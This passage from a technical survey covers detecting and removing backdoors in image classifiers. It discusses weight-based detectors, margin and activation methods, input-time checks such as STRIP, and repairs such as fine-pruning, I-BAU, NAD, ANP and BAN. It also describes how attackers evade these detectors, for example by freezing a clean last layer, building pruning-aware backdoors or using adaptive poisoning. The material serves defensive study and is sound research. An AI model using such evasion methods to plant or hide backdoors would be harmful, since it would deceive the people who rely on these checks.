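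1 / (1 + e^−(W·T + b)),

where W and b are numbers fitted to the labelled examples. On the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11, this simple formula reached an AUC of 0.99. On the object detectors of round 13 it reached 0.52, barely better than guessing, although the best other method scored 0.93. The backdoors in round 13 were evidently detectable, but not by this method.

The examples have to match the suspect model partly because a network's internal units can be arranged in different orders. Suppose one unit responds to red areas and another to straight edges. If someone swaps the two units along with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same answers, but many weights are now in different places. Two networks trained from different random weights usually have their units in unrelated orders, so weight number 5,000 in one doesn't correspond to weight number 5,000 in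 the other. Networks retrained from the same starting model mostly keep their units in place, so their weights can be meaningfully compared one by one.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. Most TrojAI models started from published pretrained networks. On another set of models trained from random weights, the method's AUC was only 0.54 for digit classifiers and 0.71 for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Sorting the weights in each block by size, which discards their positions, raised these figures to 0.87 and 1.00. For the ResNets in round 11, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. (Reese and colleagues also report 0.99 with sorting for round 11 as a whole, so the size of that loss is uncertain.)

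Larger models are harder to inspect this way. An attacker can spread the backdoor over many small changes, and the inspector has more possible clues to choose from, so they need more example models to avoid picking up coincidences. Round 11 supplied 288 training models and round 13 only 121. Someone who downloads a single unusual model is unlikely to have even that many similar models, clean and poisoned, to compare it with.

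An alarm from a weight classifier is also hard to confirm, because the classifier outputs only a probability, with no trigger to test. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and reconstructing the trigger only for the models it flags.

### Comparing the final weights for each class

An inspector without reference models can compare a model's classes with each other, much as Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes. The quickest place to look is the last layer, where the score of class i is

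z_i = w_i·a + b_i.

Here a is the list of activations from the previous layer, w_i holds the weights for class i, and b_i is the bias, a constant. In most image networks these activations can't be negative, so larger weights raise the class's score on every kind of picture. A trigger has to make the model choose the target class whatever the picture shows, so training tends to make that class's weights more positive.

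One TrojAI team adds up the weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the largest sum and the next largest by the full range. If nine classes have sums ranging from 2 to 5 and the tenth has 11, Q is (11 − 5) / (11 − 2), or 0.67. If the tenth had 6, Q would be 0.25, which is unremarkable for ten values.

The sum of a class's last-layer weights isn't always enough to reveal a backdoor. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined poisoned CIFAR-10 models and found that the backdoor changes different parts of the last layer in different networks. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target class had ordinary weights on average but the largest bias. In other models, the average looked normal and only the shape of the weight distribution was unusual.

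The detector DFBScanner combines several measures of how unusual each class's weights and bias are. If the scores differ enough from a stored pattern typical of clean models, it flags the model as poisoned and identifies the class with the highest score as the target. In a benchmark with more than 5,000 poisoned models, 12 network designs and 20 kinds of trigger, it detected 97.17% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. It took about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. Competing detectors that needed no images detected less than 64.08% of the poisoned models.

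The developers measured these rates on their own benchmark and chose the detector's measures by how useful they were for detection in different settings, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar attack. Even at the reported rates, most alarms could be false. If a model-sharing site scanned 10,000 models and 10 of them were poisoned, it would get about 95 false alarms and 10 correct ones. A slower detector could then check those 105 models instead of all 10,000.

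An attacker who controls training might also be able to keep the backdoor out of the last layer by copying that layer from a clean model, freezing it, and training only the earlier layers on poisoned images. A detector that examines only the last layer could not then distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one.

BARBIE, a detector presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, examines more of the network. It uses the later layers to calculate a "relative competition score", which measures how far the internal representations of poisoned models differ from those of clean ones. It also needs no images, but it has to run a calculation for every possible target class. Yu and colleagues, who developed a competing detector, report that BARBIE takes more than five hours on a model with 200 classes.

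### The largest possible margin

MMBD, which the previous section described in combination with CSO, detects backdoors from the scores a model can produce rather than from its weights. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) developed it in *MM-BD* for inspectors who have no clean images and don't want to guess the trigger type.

For each class c, the program searches for the input x that maximises the margin

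z_c(x) − (the highest score of any other class).

The input can be any grid of pixel values and usually doesn't look like anything recognizable. The search starts from 30 random inputs, adjusts each one in small steps to increase the margin, and keeps the largest margin it finds.

Wang and colleagues expect the target class to stand out because the trigger is the same, or nearly the same, in every poisoned picture. The network overfits to the trigger by raising the target class's score and lowering all the others. Ordinary pictures of birds vary in species, pose and lighting, so no single pattern appears in all of them.

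They support this with a short argument about a linear classifier, which scores class c as w_c·x. Assume that every training picture gets its given label by a margin of at least τ. Let x be a clean stop sign (class s), and let x + v be the same picture with the trigger v added and the false label t. Then:

- for the clean picture, (w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ
- for the poisoned picture, (w_t − w_s)·(x + v) ≥ τ

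Adding the two inequalities gives (w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ. The trigger has to cancel the margin for "stop" and then create an equal margin for the target, so it contributes at least twice the margin that an ordinary picture needs. But this minimum applies only to the target class, and a clean class with a strong natural feature could reach a similar value.

The detector tests whether the largest margin is an outlier by fitting a distribution to the margins of all the other classes, then correcting for the number of classes as described earlier for CSO-LLM. With ten classes, a margin that exceeds 99% of the fitted distribution has a p-value of 1 − 0.99^9, or about 0.09, so the detector does not flag the model. A margin that exceeds 99.9% has a p-value of about 0.009, and the detector flags the model.

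At a threshold of 0.05, MMBD should flag about 5% of clean models. Yang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MMBD, found false alarms in 14% of their clean CIFAR-10 trials, 24% on road signs and 22% on Tiny-ImageNet. This may be partly because a ten-class model provides only nine margins for fitting the curve, which is very few for judging how rare an extreme value is.

### Weak triggers and strong natural features

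A weak trigger can be hard to detect when its target class is naturally easy to recognise. Suppose the largest margins of the clean classes in a model run from 15 to 30, and the target class gets 18 from its natural features and 8 from the trigger. Its total of 26 falls within the clean range. If the inspector could remove the natural part from every class, the clean classes would drop to nearly zero and the target class would stand out at 8.

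CSO does this approximately, using the penalty described in the previous section. It identifies a class's natural features by searching for activations that are both necessary and sufficient for the network to recognise clean pictures of the class.

The gains were largest for some attacks that MMBD mostly missed. On CIFAR-10, CSO raised the detection rate from 30% to 76% for the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. For a faint chessboard pattern that worked on one source class, the rate rose from 32% to 78%, and from 0% to 66% when the attacker also added the pattern to correctly labelled pictures. For BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, the rate rose from 0% to only 36%. The false alarm rate also fell, from 22% to 12% on Tiny-ImageNet.

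CSO needs a strong enough penalty and natural features from a late layer. When Yang and colleagues cut the penalty to a quarter of its usual weight, detection of a patch with one source class fell from 96% to 70%. Applying CSO to the ninth convolutional layer of the ResNet-18 instead of the last reduced detection of the same attack to 74%. CSO also needs clean pictures, which MMBD does not.

### Finding the poison in the training data

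A team that still has its training pictures can check them for poisoned ones. If some of the pictures labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a yellow square, the network relies on different features to classify them than it does for real speed limit signs. Its activations for pictures with that label may therefore fall into two groups.

Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for poisoned pictures in the training set. It runs every training picture through the network, records the activations of the last hidden layer and sorts them by label. For each label, it compresses the activations to a few numbers per picture and divides the pictures into two clusters. The clusters are usually fairly even in size if the class is clean, but in a poisoned class the pictures with the trigger tend to form a small cluster of their own.

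Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Mądry from the same year, gives every picture a score instead. It takes the following steps for each label:

1. Record the activations of all pictures with that label in a late layer.
2. Subtract the average, so that the activations are centred on zero.
3. Find the direction in which the centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector.
4. Project each picture's activations onto that direction and square the result to get its score.
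5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

Here is a small example with ten pictures and two activations per picture. Eight are genuine speed-limit signs, four with a first activation of 0 and four with a first activation of 2. The other two are stop signs with the yellow square, and their first activation is 6. In each group, the second activation is 2 for half the pictures and 4 for the other half.

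The average of the first activation is (4 × 0 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 6) / 10 = 2, so the centred values are −2, 0 and 4. Their squares add up to 4 × 4 + 4 × 0 + 2 × 16 = 48. The second activation has an average of 3 and centred values of −1 and 1, whose squares add up to 10. The two activations are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest variation is the first activation. The genuine signs score 4 or 0 and the poisoned ones score 16. Defenders usually remove somewhat more pictures than they expect to be poisoned, so they might discard three here and lose one genuine sign.

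The method can fail when too few of the pictures are poisoned. If a share ε of them is poisoned and the trigger shifts their average activations by a distance D, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. In the same example, ε = 0.2 and D = 5, so the shift adds 4, out of a total variance of 4.8. If only 1% of the pictures were poisoned, it would add about 0.25. An ordinary difference, such as whether a photograph shows day or night, could then easily produce more variation and become the top direction, so the scores would rank pictures by time of day.

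Both methods depend on the poison being in the stored training set. They can't detect a backdoor if the attacker edited the weights directly, or added the trigger inside the training code as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did. A person who downloads a finished model normally can't use them.

### Checking pictures as they arrive

The operator of a deployed model can check incoming images for a trigger. STRIP (2019), by Gao and colleagues, flags an image if the model's predictions change little when other images are blended into it. It makes many copies of the incoming image, overlays a different clean image on each one and records the predictions. An ordinary stop sign blended with a tree, a dog or another sign becomes hard to classify, so the predictions vary. If the image contains a strong trigger, the model still assigns most of the copies to the target class.

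STRIP measures this with entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives to class i. It averages the entropy over all the copies. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.85 bits, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have 0.24 bits. The operator measures the entropy of known clean pictures, sets a threshold that only a small share of them fall below, and flags any new picture that falls below it.

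SCALE-UP (2023) brightens the incoming picture instead of overlaying other pictures on it. It multiplies all pixel values by two, three and so on, caps them at the maximum, and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. Pictures with the trigger tend to keep their label more often than clean ones. The method needs only the predicted label, so it also works with an online service that doesn't return probabilities.

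STRIP relies on a trigger that overrides everything else in the picture, so that the prediction stays stable under overlays. If the wrong answer depends on the original class, as when every 3 becomes a 4 and every 4 becomes a 5, an overlay that hides the original digit also makes the wrong answer unstable, and STRIP can miss the backdoor. Wang and colleagues note that triggers that vary from image to image can also get past defences that expect one common pattern. A clean picture that is unusually easy to recognise may keep the same prediction under any overlay and cause a false alarm.

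### Flagging pictures and clearing a model

A check on incoming pictures is designed to detect triggers, so it can't show that a model is clean. If STRIP flags nothing for a month, the model may be clean, or nobody may have used the trigger. The operator has to run the check on every picture for as long as the model is in use, which takes extra computing. If the check catches 95% of triggered pictures, an attacker who can try repeatedly will succeed about once in 20 attempts. But the check can block attacks on a suspect model that has to stay in service, which a check on the model itself can't do.

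Xu and colleagues tested how well methods that score individual pictures can judge a whole model. For spectral signatures and STRIP, they averaged the scores of all training pictures to get one score per model. The table gives the resulting AUCs. In the last column, the trigger shifts every label to the next one.

| Detector | Digits, patch | Digits, blend | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blend | CIFAR-10, shifted labels |
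|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Activation clustering | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Spectral signatures | 0.56 | 0.50 or less | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.50 or less |
| STRIP | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.50 or less |

Spectral signatures and STRIP may still be good at finding poisoned pictures despite their low figures, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A model's overall score is an average over all the training pictures, so if only 5% are poisoned, even a method that ranks every one of them first may barely change it. The comparison is fairer to Neural Cleanse, which was designed to judge models, but it assumes a single target class, so it couldn't be expected to find shifted labels.

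### When the poison does not stand out

Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned pictures produce activations that are separable from those of clean pictures with the same label. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi and colleagues tested this assumption by designing attacks to remove the separation. They added the trigger to some additional pictures but kept their correct labels, so the network couldn't learn to predict the target class from the trigger alone. They also used a weaker or partial trigger in training and the full trigger in the attack. The activations of poisoned pictures then reflect more of the pictures' ordinary features and overlap with those of clean pictures, so methods that look for a separate group can miss them.

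Tajalli and colleagues studied where ten backdoor attacks leave traces, including Qi's patch and blended attacks. They measured how much the trigger changes the picture, how clearly triggered and clean pictures separate in the network's activations, and how strongly the backdoor depends on a few identifiable parts of the weights. The table summarises how large these traces are, with the attacks grouped into families.

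| Attack family | Picture | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch or blend | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Hard-to-see triggers, such as WaNet | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Qi's adaptive attacks | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Correct labels, such as Narcissus | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls the training or edits the weights | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

No attack family left only small traces across the weights, activations and incoming images. An attack that hides well from one kind of detector is therefore often exposed to another, so it makes sense to combine detectors that use different evidence. But results from ten attacks can't prove that a backdoor must leave a large trace somewhere, and most of the ten weren't designed to hide in all three places at once.

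Hiding the backdoor's trace in the activations also made the attack less reliable. With 5% of the training data poisoned, Qi's patch attack succeeded on only 30.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 20.2% of Imagenette pictures. With 0.3% poisoned, it succeeded on 92.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures but less than 3% of pictures in each of the other three datasets. The blended version succeeded more often, on at least 90% of pictures in three of the four datasets with 5% poisoned. A backdoor that rarely works will leave little trace, so Tajalli and colleagues advise against taking a small trace as a sign of successful hiding unless the attack also works.

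A backdoor can be detectable in the weights even when it isn't in the activations. Yu and colleagues found models in which the activations of clean and poisoned pictures overlapped, yet the target class still had the largest weights or bias in the last layer. Yang and colleagues report that MMBD with CSO performed well against Qi's blended attack without using any poisoned pictures. But CSO also assumes separability, because it can suppress a class's natural features without suppressing the trigger only if the two are reasonably distinct inside the network.

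An inspector would also see less than Tajalli measured. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could compare the activations of the same pictures with and without the trigger. Someone with only the finished model doesn't have the triggered pictures, and without them even a trace that is large in this comparison may be very hard to find.

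## Removing a backdoor, and tests of what remains

An owner who suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. A repair changes the weights so that the trigger stops working while ordinary pictures keep their correct labels. Most repairs need some trusted clean pictures, usually between a few hundred and a few thousand. In their developers' tests, the better ones typically cut the original trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to roughly chance and lower clean accuracy by one to three percentage points. There is much less evidence that these repairs remove the backdoor itself, because most tests try only the trigger that the researchers planted.

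The chance-level attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 is about 10% in studies that count pictures of the target class and about 1% in studies that leave them out. Rates of 9% in one study and 1% in another can therefore both mean that the trigger has stopped working.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on clean pictures with correct labels. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that this took less than an hour for AlexNet, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

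Fine-tuning on clean pictures can leave a backdoor untouched. In each training step, the change to a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. If a unit responds only to the trigger, its activation on clean pictures is zero, so the weights that carry its output to the next layer don't change. In the usual kind of network, the weights leading into a unit stuck at zero don't change either.

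Fine-Pruning removes these units before fine-tuning:

1. Run clean pictures through the network and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove units one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune what is left on clean pictures.

On a face recogniser, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0% and left clean accuracy at 97.8%. On a road-sign network whose trigger could cause any wrong answer, the ASR fell from 99% to 29%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. Pruning alone had to remove 68% to 82% of the layer's units before the backdoors failed. This was possible only because the networks barely used most of those units on clean pictures.

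An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same units that the network uses to classify clean images. Pruning a face recogniser poisoned in this way disabled the backdoor only after accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning works better here because the shared units are active on clean images, so training can change their weights. It reduced the same network's attack success rate to 0%. Combining pruning with fine-tuning is meant to work against both attackers who expect pruning and those who don't.

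Later experiments show how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on the learning rate, the size of each training step. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned poisoned CIFAR-10 networks on 500 clean pictures. For a blended trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 47%. Doubling the learning rate cut it to 10%, but also doubled the average loss of clean accuracy over six attacks, from 3.5 to 7.0 points. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, used a smaller learning rate. Fine-tuning left the ASR at 99.99% for a blended trigger and 87.81% for a patch, but cut it to 1.10% for a warp trigger. An owner who can measure only clean accuracy could not tell these outcomes apart.

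### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

If the owner has reconstructed a trigger, the obvious repair is to paste it onto clean pictures, keep their correct labels and train the network a little longer. The network then learns to ignore the pattern. Pasting in the trigger also activates the trigger-specific units during training, which plain fine-tuning doesn't do.

The repair can only be as good as the reconstructed trigger. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the repair using Neural Cleanse and 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack success rate (ASR) of a white-square patch fell from 98% to 9%, which is chance level in their test, while clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.4%. After the repair, a blended trigger still worked on 34% of pictures, and a smooth, faint trigger on 47%. When the trigger shifted every label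 to the next one, the ASR fell only from 85% to 83%. When the model had seven triggers for seven of the ten classes, Neural Cleanse found no trigger to unlearn.

Knowing the exact trigger isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) retrained poisoned networks on correctly labelled pictures that carried either the original trigger or one reconstructed by Qiao's method. This cut the success rate of a BadNets patch to below 5%, but worked far less well against the label-consistent attack. They suggest that retraining works when a few units produce the backdoor behaviour, and fails when the attack combines a stronger trigger with distorted pictures.

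### Repair as a contest between pattern and weights

Zeng and colleagues point out that reconstructing a trigger and unlearning it are two halves of one problem. Let θ stand for the network's weights, and let δ be a pattern added to every clean picture x_i, whose correct label is y_i. The repair looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i) ].

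The inner part of the formula finds the single pattern, no larger than C, that most damages the network's answers. The outer part changes the weights so that even this pattern does little damage. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but computes a separate pattern for each picture. The formula doesn't include a target class, so the method doesn't require guessing how many classes the attacker chose.

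Simply alternating between the two parts gave erratic results over 20 runs. One reason is that the most damaging pattern changes whenever the weights do. If H is the average loss and δ(θ) is the pattern that the search finds for the current weights, the loss changes with the weights at the rate

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ.

Alternating uses only the first term. The second term would be zero if the search always reached a true maximum inside the size limit, but in practice the search stops before reaching one. Zeng and colleagues' method, I-BAU, estimates both terms.

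On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean pictures and seven triggers tested one at a time, I-BAU cut the average ASR from 99.6% to 10.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.3%. Against attacks that shifted labels, it cut the ASR from 85% to 10%, but accuracy fell by six points. It took about seven seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20%. With only 100 clean pictures, it cut the ASR of a watermark trigger from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

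These CIFAR-10 results make I-BAU look slightly better than it would in practice. The researchers report its results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective rival. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but a real owner can't measure the ASR and wouldn't know which rival was most effective or when to stop.

### Copying a cleaner network's attention

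Li and colleagues developed neural attention distillation (NAD) to repair poisoned networks. The owner first fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean pictures. This copy, the "teacher", then stays fixed while the original, the "student", trains on the same pictures and learns to respond to the same regions as the teacher.

A convolutional layer produces one grid of activations per channel, which records where in the picture that channel responds. NAD squares the activations and adds them up over all the channels, so each layer yields one map A of how strongly it responds to each region. The student minimises

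loss(f(x), y) + β · Σ ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖,

where A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps and the sum runs over several layers. In a poisoned network, the maps for a triggered picture concentrate on the trigger. Fine-tuning has already weakened this in the teacher, and the extra term weakens it further in the student. Li and colleagues say that backdoor units receive a correction through the map even when clean pictures don't activate them. That is probably true only of units that respond weakly, since a unit at exactly zero has no effect on a sum of squares.

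With 5% of the clean training data, NAD reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. With 1% of the data, the ASR was still 35.9%. Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, which isn't possible for an owner who doesn't know the attack. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that neural attention distillation (NAD) could leave a noticeable attack success rate. Their version also matches the relations between attention maps from different layers, and at best it reduced the attack success rate by 94.85% more than NAD did.

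### Removing or retraining the most sensitive units

Wu and Wang search for backdoor units using only clean pictures. They scale each unit's weights and bias up or down slightly, choosing the changes that most increase the loss on those pictures. Poisoned networks fail under smaller changes than clean ones do, and most of their mistakes go to the target class. The scaling apparently activates units that are normally inactive on clean pictures.

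Their repair, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives each unit a mask m between 0 and 1 and minimises

α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b),

where L is the loss on clean pictures, w and b are the weights and biases, and δ and ξ are the most damaging changes within a set limit. The first term keeps the network accurate and the second makes it stable. At the end, the program removes every unit whose mask is below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 units, so there are few masks to learn and 500 clean pictures are enough. Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.5%.

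BAN, which Xu and colleagues designed to detect and repair backdoored models, uses the same kind of disturbance but retrains all the weights instead of removing any part of the network. It trains the model to give correct answers both with and without the disturbance, using a set of clean pictures 5% the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate over five attacks from 99.3% to 2.2%, and clean accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

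BAN lowered clean accuracy more on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracy of a network with a warp trigger fell from 58.3% to 50.7%. Plain fine-tuning did about as well, with an accuracy of 51.5% and an ASR of 1.3%, compared with 0.9% for BAN. BAN's advantage on CIFAR-10 came mainly from patch and blend triggers, which Xu and colleagues didn't include in their Tiny-ImageNet repair tests. It is therefore uncertain whether the disturbance helps on larger tasks.

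### How the repairs compare

The table gives averages in percent. The unlearning row comes from Zeng and colleagues' tests of Neural Cleanse, and each of the other rows comes from the study that introduced the method. One of the six attacks in the NAD row was on German road signs, and all other attacks in the table were on CIFAR-10.

| Repair | Clean pictures | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
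|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning a reconstructed trigger | 5,000 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| I-BAU | 5,000 | 99.6 | 10.5 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| NAD | about 2,500 | 99.0 | 7.2 | 83.5 | 80.8 |
| ANP | 500 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 |
| BAN | about 2,500 | 99.3 | 2.2 | 93.8 | 92.4 |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the networks, attacks and ways of counting differ. The next table shows how much these differences affect the results, using the studies' tests of older methods. It gives the ASR, in percent, of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 after repair.

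| Study | Network | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Small WideResNet | 17.2 | 99.7 | 4.8 |
| Wu and Wang | ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 5.3 | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | Small VGG | – | 96.7 | 11.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 87.8 | – | – |

Fine-Pruning almost completely suppressed the patch in one study and did almost nothing in two others. It worked in the study with the fewest clean pictures, so more clean data can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suspect that their network's last layer has so few units that clean and backdoor behaviour share them. NAD can also do badly on some data. When Zeng and colleagues ran it on a patch-poisoned network for German road signs, clean accuracy fell from 97.7% to 15.2%. They blame NAD's standard preparation step, which mirrors pictures at random. Mirroring a road sign can change its meaning, unlike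 mirroring a picture of a cat.

Newer repair methods try to use less clean data or make fewer assumptions. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning* (2024) describes a method that makes the network unlearn and then relearn. It reports that, with 1% of the clean data, the method made 12 kinds of backdoor succeed much less often without reducing clean accuracy. The tests covered four datasets and three network designs, including a vision transformer.

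BPO, a repair method from 2026, has the defender plant a second backdoor over the attacker's and then unlearn it, in the hope that both disappear. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) adapted BPO to a model that retrieves text documents. The defender's backdoor reached a 100% success rate when planted and fell to 0% after unlearning, but the attacker's backdoor survived. This shows that a network can stop responding to one trigger entirely and still respond to another. It isn't evidence that BPO fails on images, which it was made for.

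### Suppressing a trigger and removing a backdoor

A repair can pass the usual test without removing the backdoor. For example, suppose a network's backdoor works through one late activation, a, which adds 2a to the score for "speed limit". On a clean stop sign, a is 0 and the score for "stop" is 10. The yellow square raises a to 8, so "speed limit" scores 16 and the network predicts it instead of "stop".

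One repair might teach the network to ignore yellow squares, so that the square raises a only to 1. "Speed limit" then scores 2, and the trigger fails. But the factor of 2 remains, so any other pattern that raises a above 5 will produce the same wrong answer. Another repair might reduce the factor to 0, after which no pattern could use this route. Both repairs reduce the yellow square's attack success rate (ASR) to 0%, but only the second removes the backdoor.

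Telling the two apart requires a test that doesn't depend on the original trigger. Abad and colleagues (2026) try to provide one by measuring the backdoor's path through the network and then searching for other triggers that activate the same path.

### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues take clean pictures that the poisoned network classifies correctly and record 512 activations from a late layer. They then add the original trigger to the same pictures and record the activations again. If μ_clean and μ_trig are the two averages, the backdoor direction is

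d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

If the trigger usually raises the third activation and leaves the others alone, for example, d points along the third activation.

To check the direction d, they took the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, moved them along d without changing the pictures, and let the last layer classify the result. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved the activations, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. Moving along d therefore leads to the target class, but the test doesn't show that d is separate from the class's ordinary features. Moving a clean network's activations far enough towards those of typical birds would presumably also make it classify the pictures as birds.

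The search then alters one picture at a time to maximise

−loss(f(x′), t) + β · (φ(x′) · d),

where x′ is the altered picture, t is the target class and φ(x′) is its list of late activations. The first term rewards the attacker's answer. The second rewards activations that lie along the backdoor direction, and β sets its weight. No colour value may change by more than a fixed amount, which in the main experiments is 32/255, or about an eighth of the full range.

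Abad and colleagues ran the search on ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks that they had poisoned with four kinds of trigger. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the ResNet-18 networks assigned to the target class. The rows marked "unguided" come from a standard targeted search for adversarial examples, which uses only the first term of the formula and the same limit of 32/255.

| Dataset | Pattern | Patch | Blend | Warp | Per-image trigger |
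|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original trigger | 97.3 | 84.0 | 60.3 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Guided search | 99.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unguided search | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original trigger | 94.8 | 81.2 | 53.9 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Guided search | 96.3 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unguided search | 98.4 | 95.5 | 99.2 | 82.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Original trigger | 99.6 | 88.0 | 86.8 | 96.4 |
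| Tiny-ImageNet | Guided search | 89.5 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 63.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Unguided search | 93.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 68.8 |

On VGG-19, the guided search succeeded on between 71% and 99.99% of pictures. Across both designs, it beat the original trigger in 19 of 24 cases, though some of the original triggers were weak. The warp trigger on CIFAR-10, for example, worked on only 60% of pictures, while Nguyen and Tran reported 99.55% for their own version.

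### The same search after a repair

Abad and colleagues then repaired poisoned ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ran the guided search again. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Repair | Pattern | Patch | Blend | Warp | Per-image trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | Original trigger | 11.7 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 21.1 |
| BAN | Guided search | 80.9 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 74.2 |
| NAD | Original trigger | 8.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
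| NAD | Guided search | 63.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 85.0 |

Seven of the eight repairs succeeded almost completely by the usual measure, but a small computed change to the pictures still made the models classify most of them as the attacker's class. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs suppressed the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

Abad and colleagues' repairs differed somewhat from the published versions. They ran BAN for 10 passes over the clean data, while its developers describe 25. For NAD, they used a separate clean network trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset as the teacher, while the published method uses a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned network. An owner with that much trusted data would not need to repair the poisoned network.

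They also tried retraining on triggered pictures with correct labels, which should be the best repair against a known trigger. This reduced the success rate of the original triggers to near chance, except for the per-image ones. Many patterns that the search had found before the repair still worked afterwards, and a new search again found strong ones.

Retraining on the search's own patterns had even less effect. On a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, the search still succeeded on 97% of pictures at a limit of 8/255. This result may reflect the patterns more than the backdoor, because the search computes a different pattern for every picture and so gives the network no common pattern to unlearn.

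### What ordinary weakness could explain

Clean networks also respond to adversarial examples, and without adversarial training they are usually easy to steer towards a chosen class with changes of this size. Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which worked at chance level, and didn't run the targeted search on them as a control. The chance-level result shows only that nobody had trained those networks to recognise the triggers, though Abad and colleagues take it as confirmation that the networks have no built-in backdoor region.

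The gap is more serious because the unguided search, which ignores the backdoor direction d, did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 ResNet-18 comparisons. The search therefore doesn't need d to reach the target class. Abad and colleagues reply that guidance makes the search use the backdoor instead of some unrelated weakness, and they measured better alignment with d when they used it. But the guided search is rewarded for moving along d, so better alignment is expected. If d also contains ordinary features of the target class, that alignment doesn't show that the search used the backdoor.

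Their untargeted attacks, which push a picture away from its correct label without choosing a new one, rarely ended in the target class. For the warp trigger on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% did. Abad and colleagues contrast this with the guided search's 100% and see the gap as the benefit of aiming at the backdoor. But the untargeted attack had no reason to prefer that class, and it could change each colour value by only 8/255 in 20 steps, while the guided search had 32/255 and 200 steps. The low figure does rule out one simple idea, that a poisoned network tips over into the target class whenever someone disturbs the picture. (Sun and colleagues saw such a drift only after smoothing the network and allowing much larger changes.)

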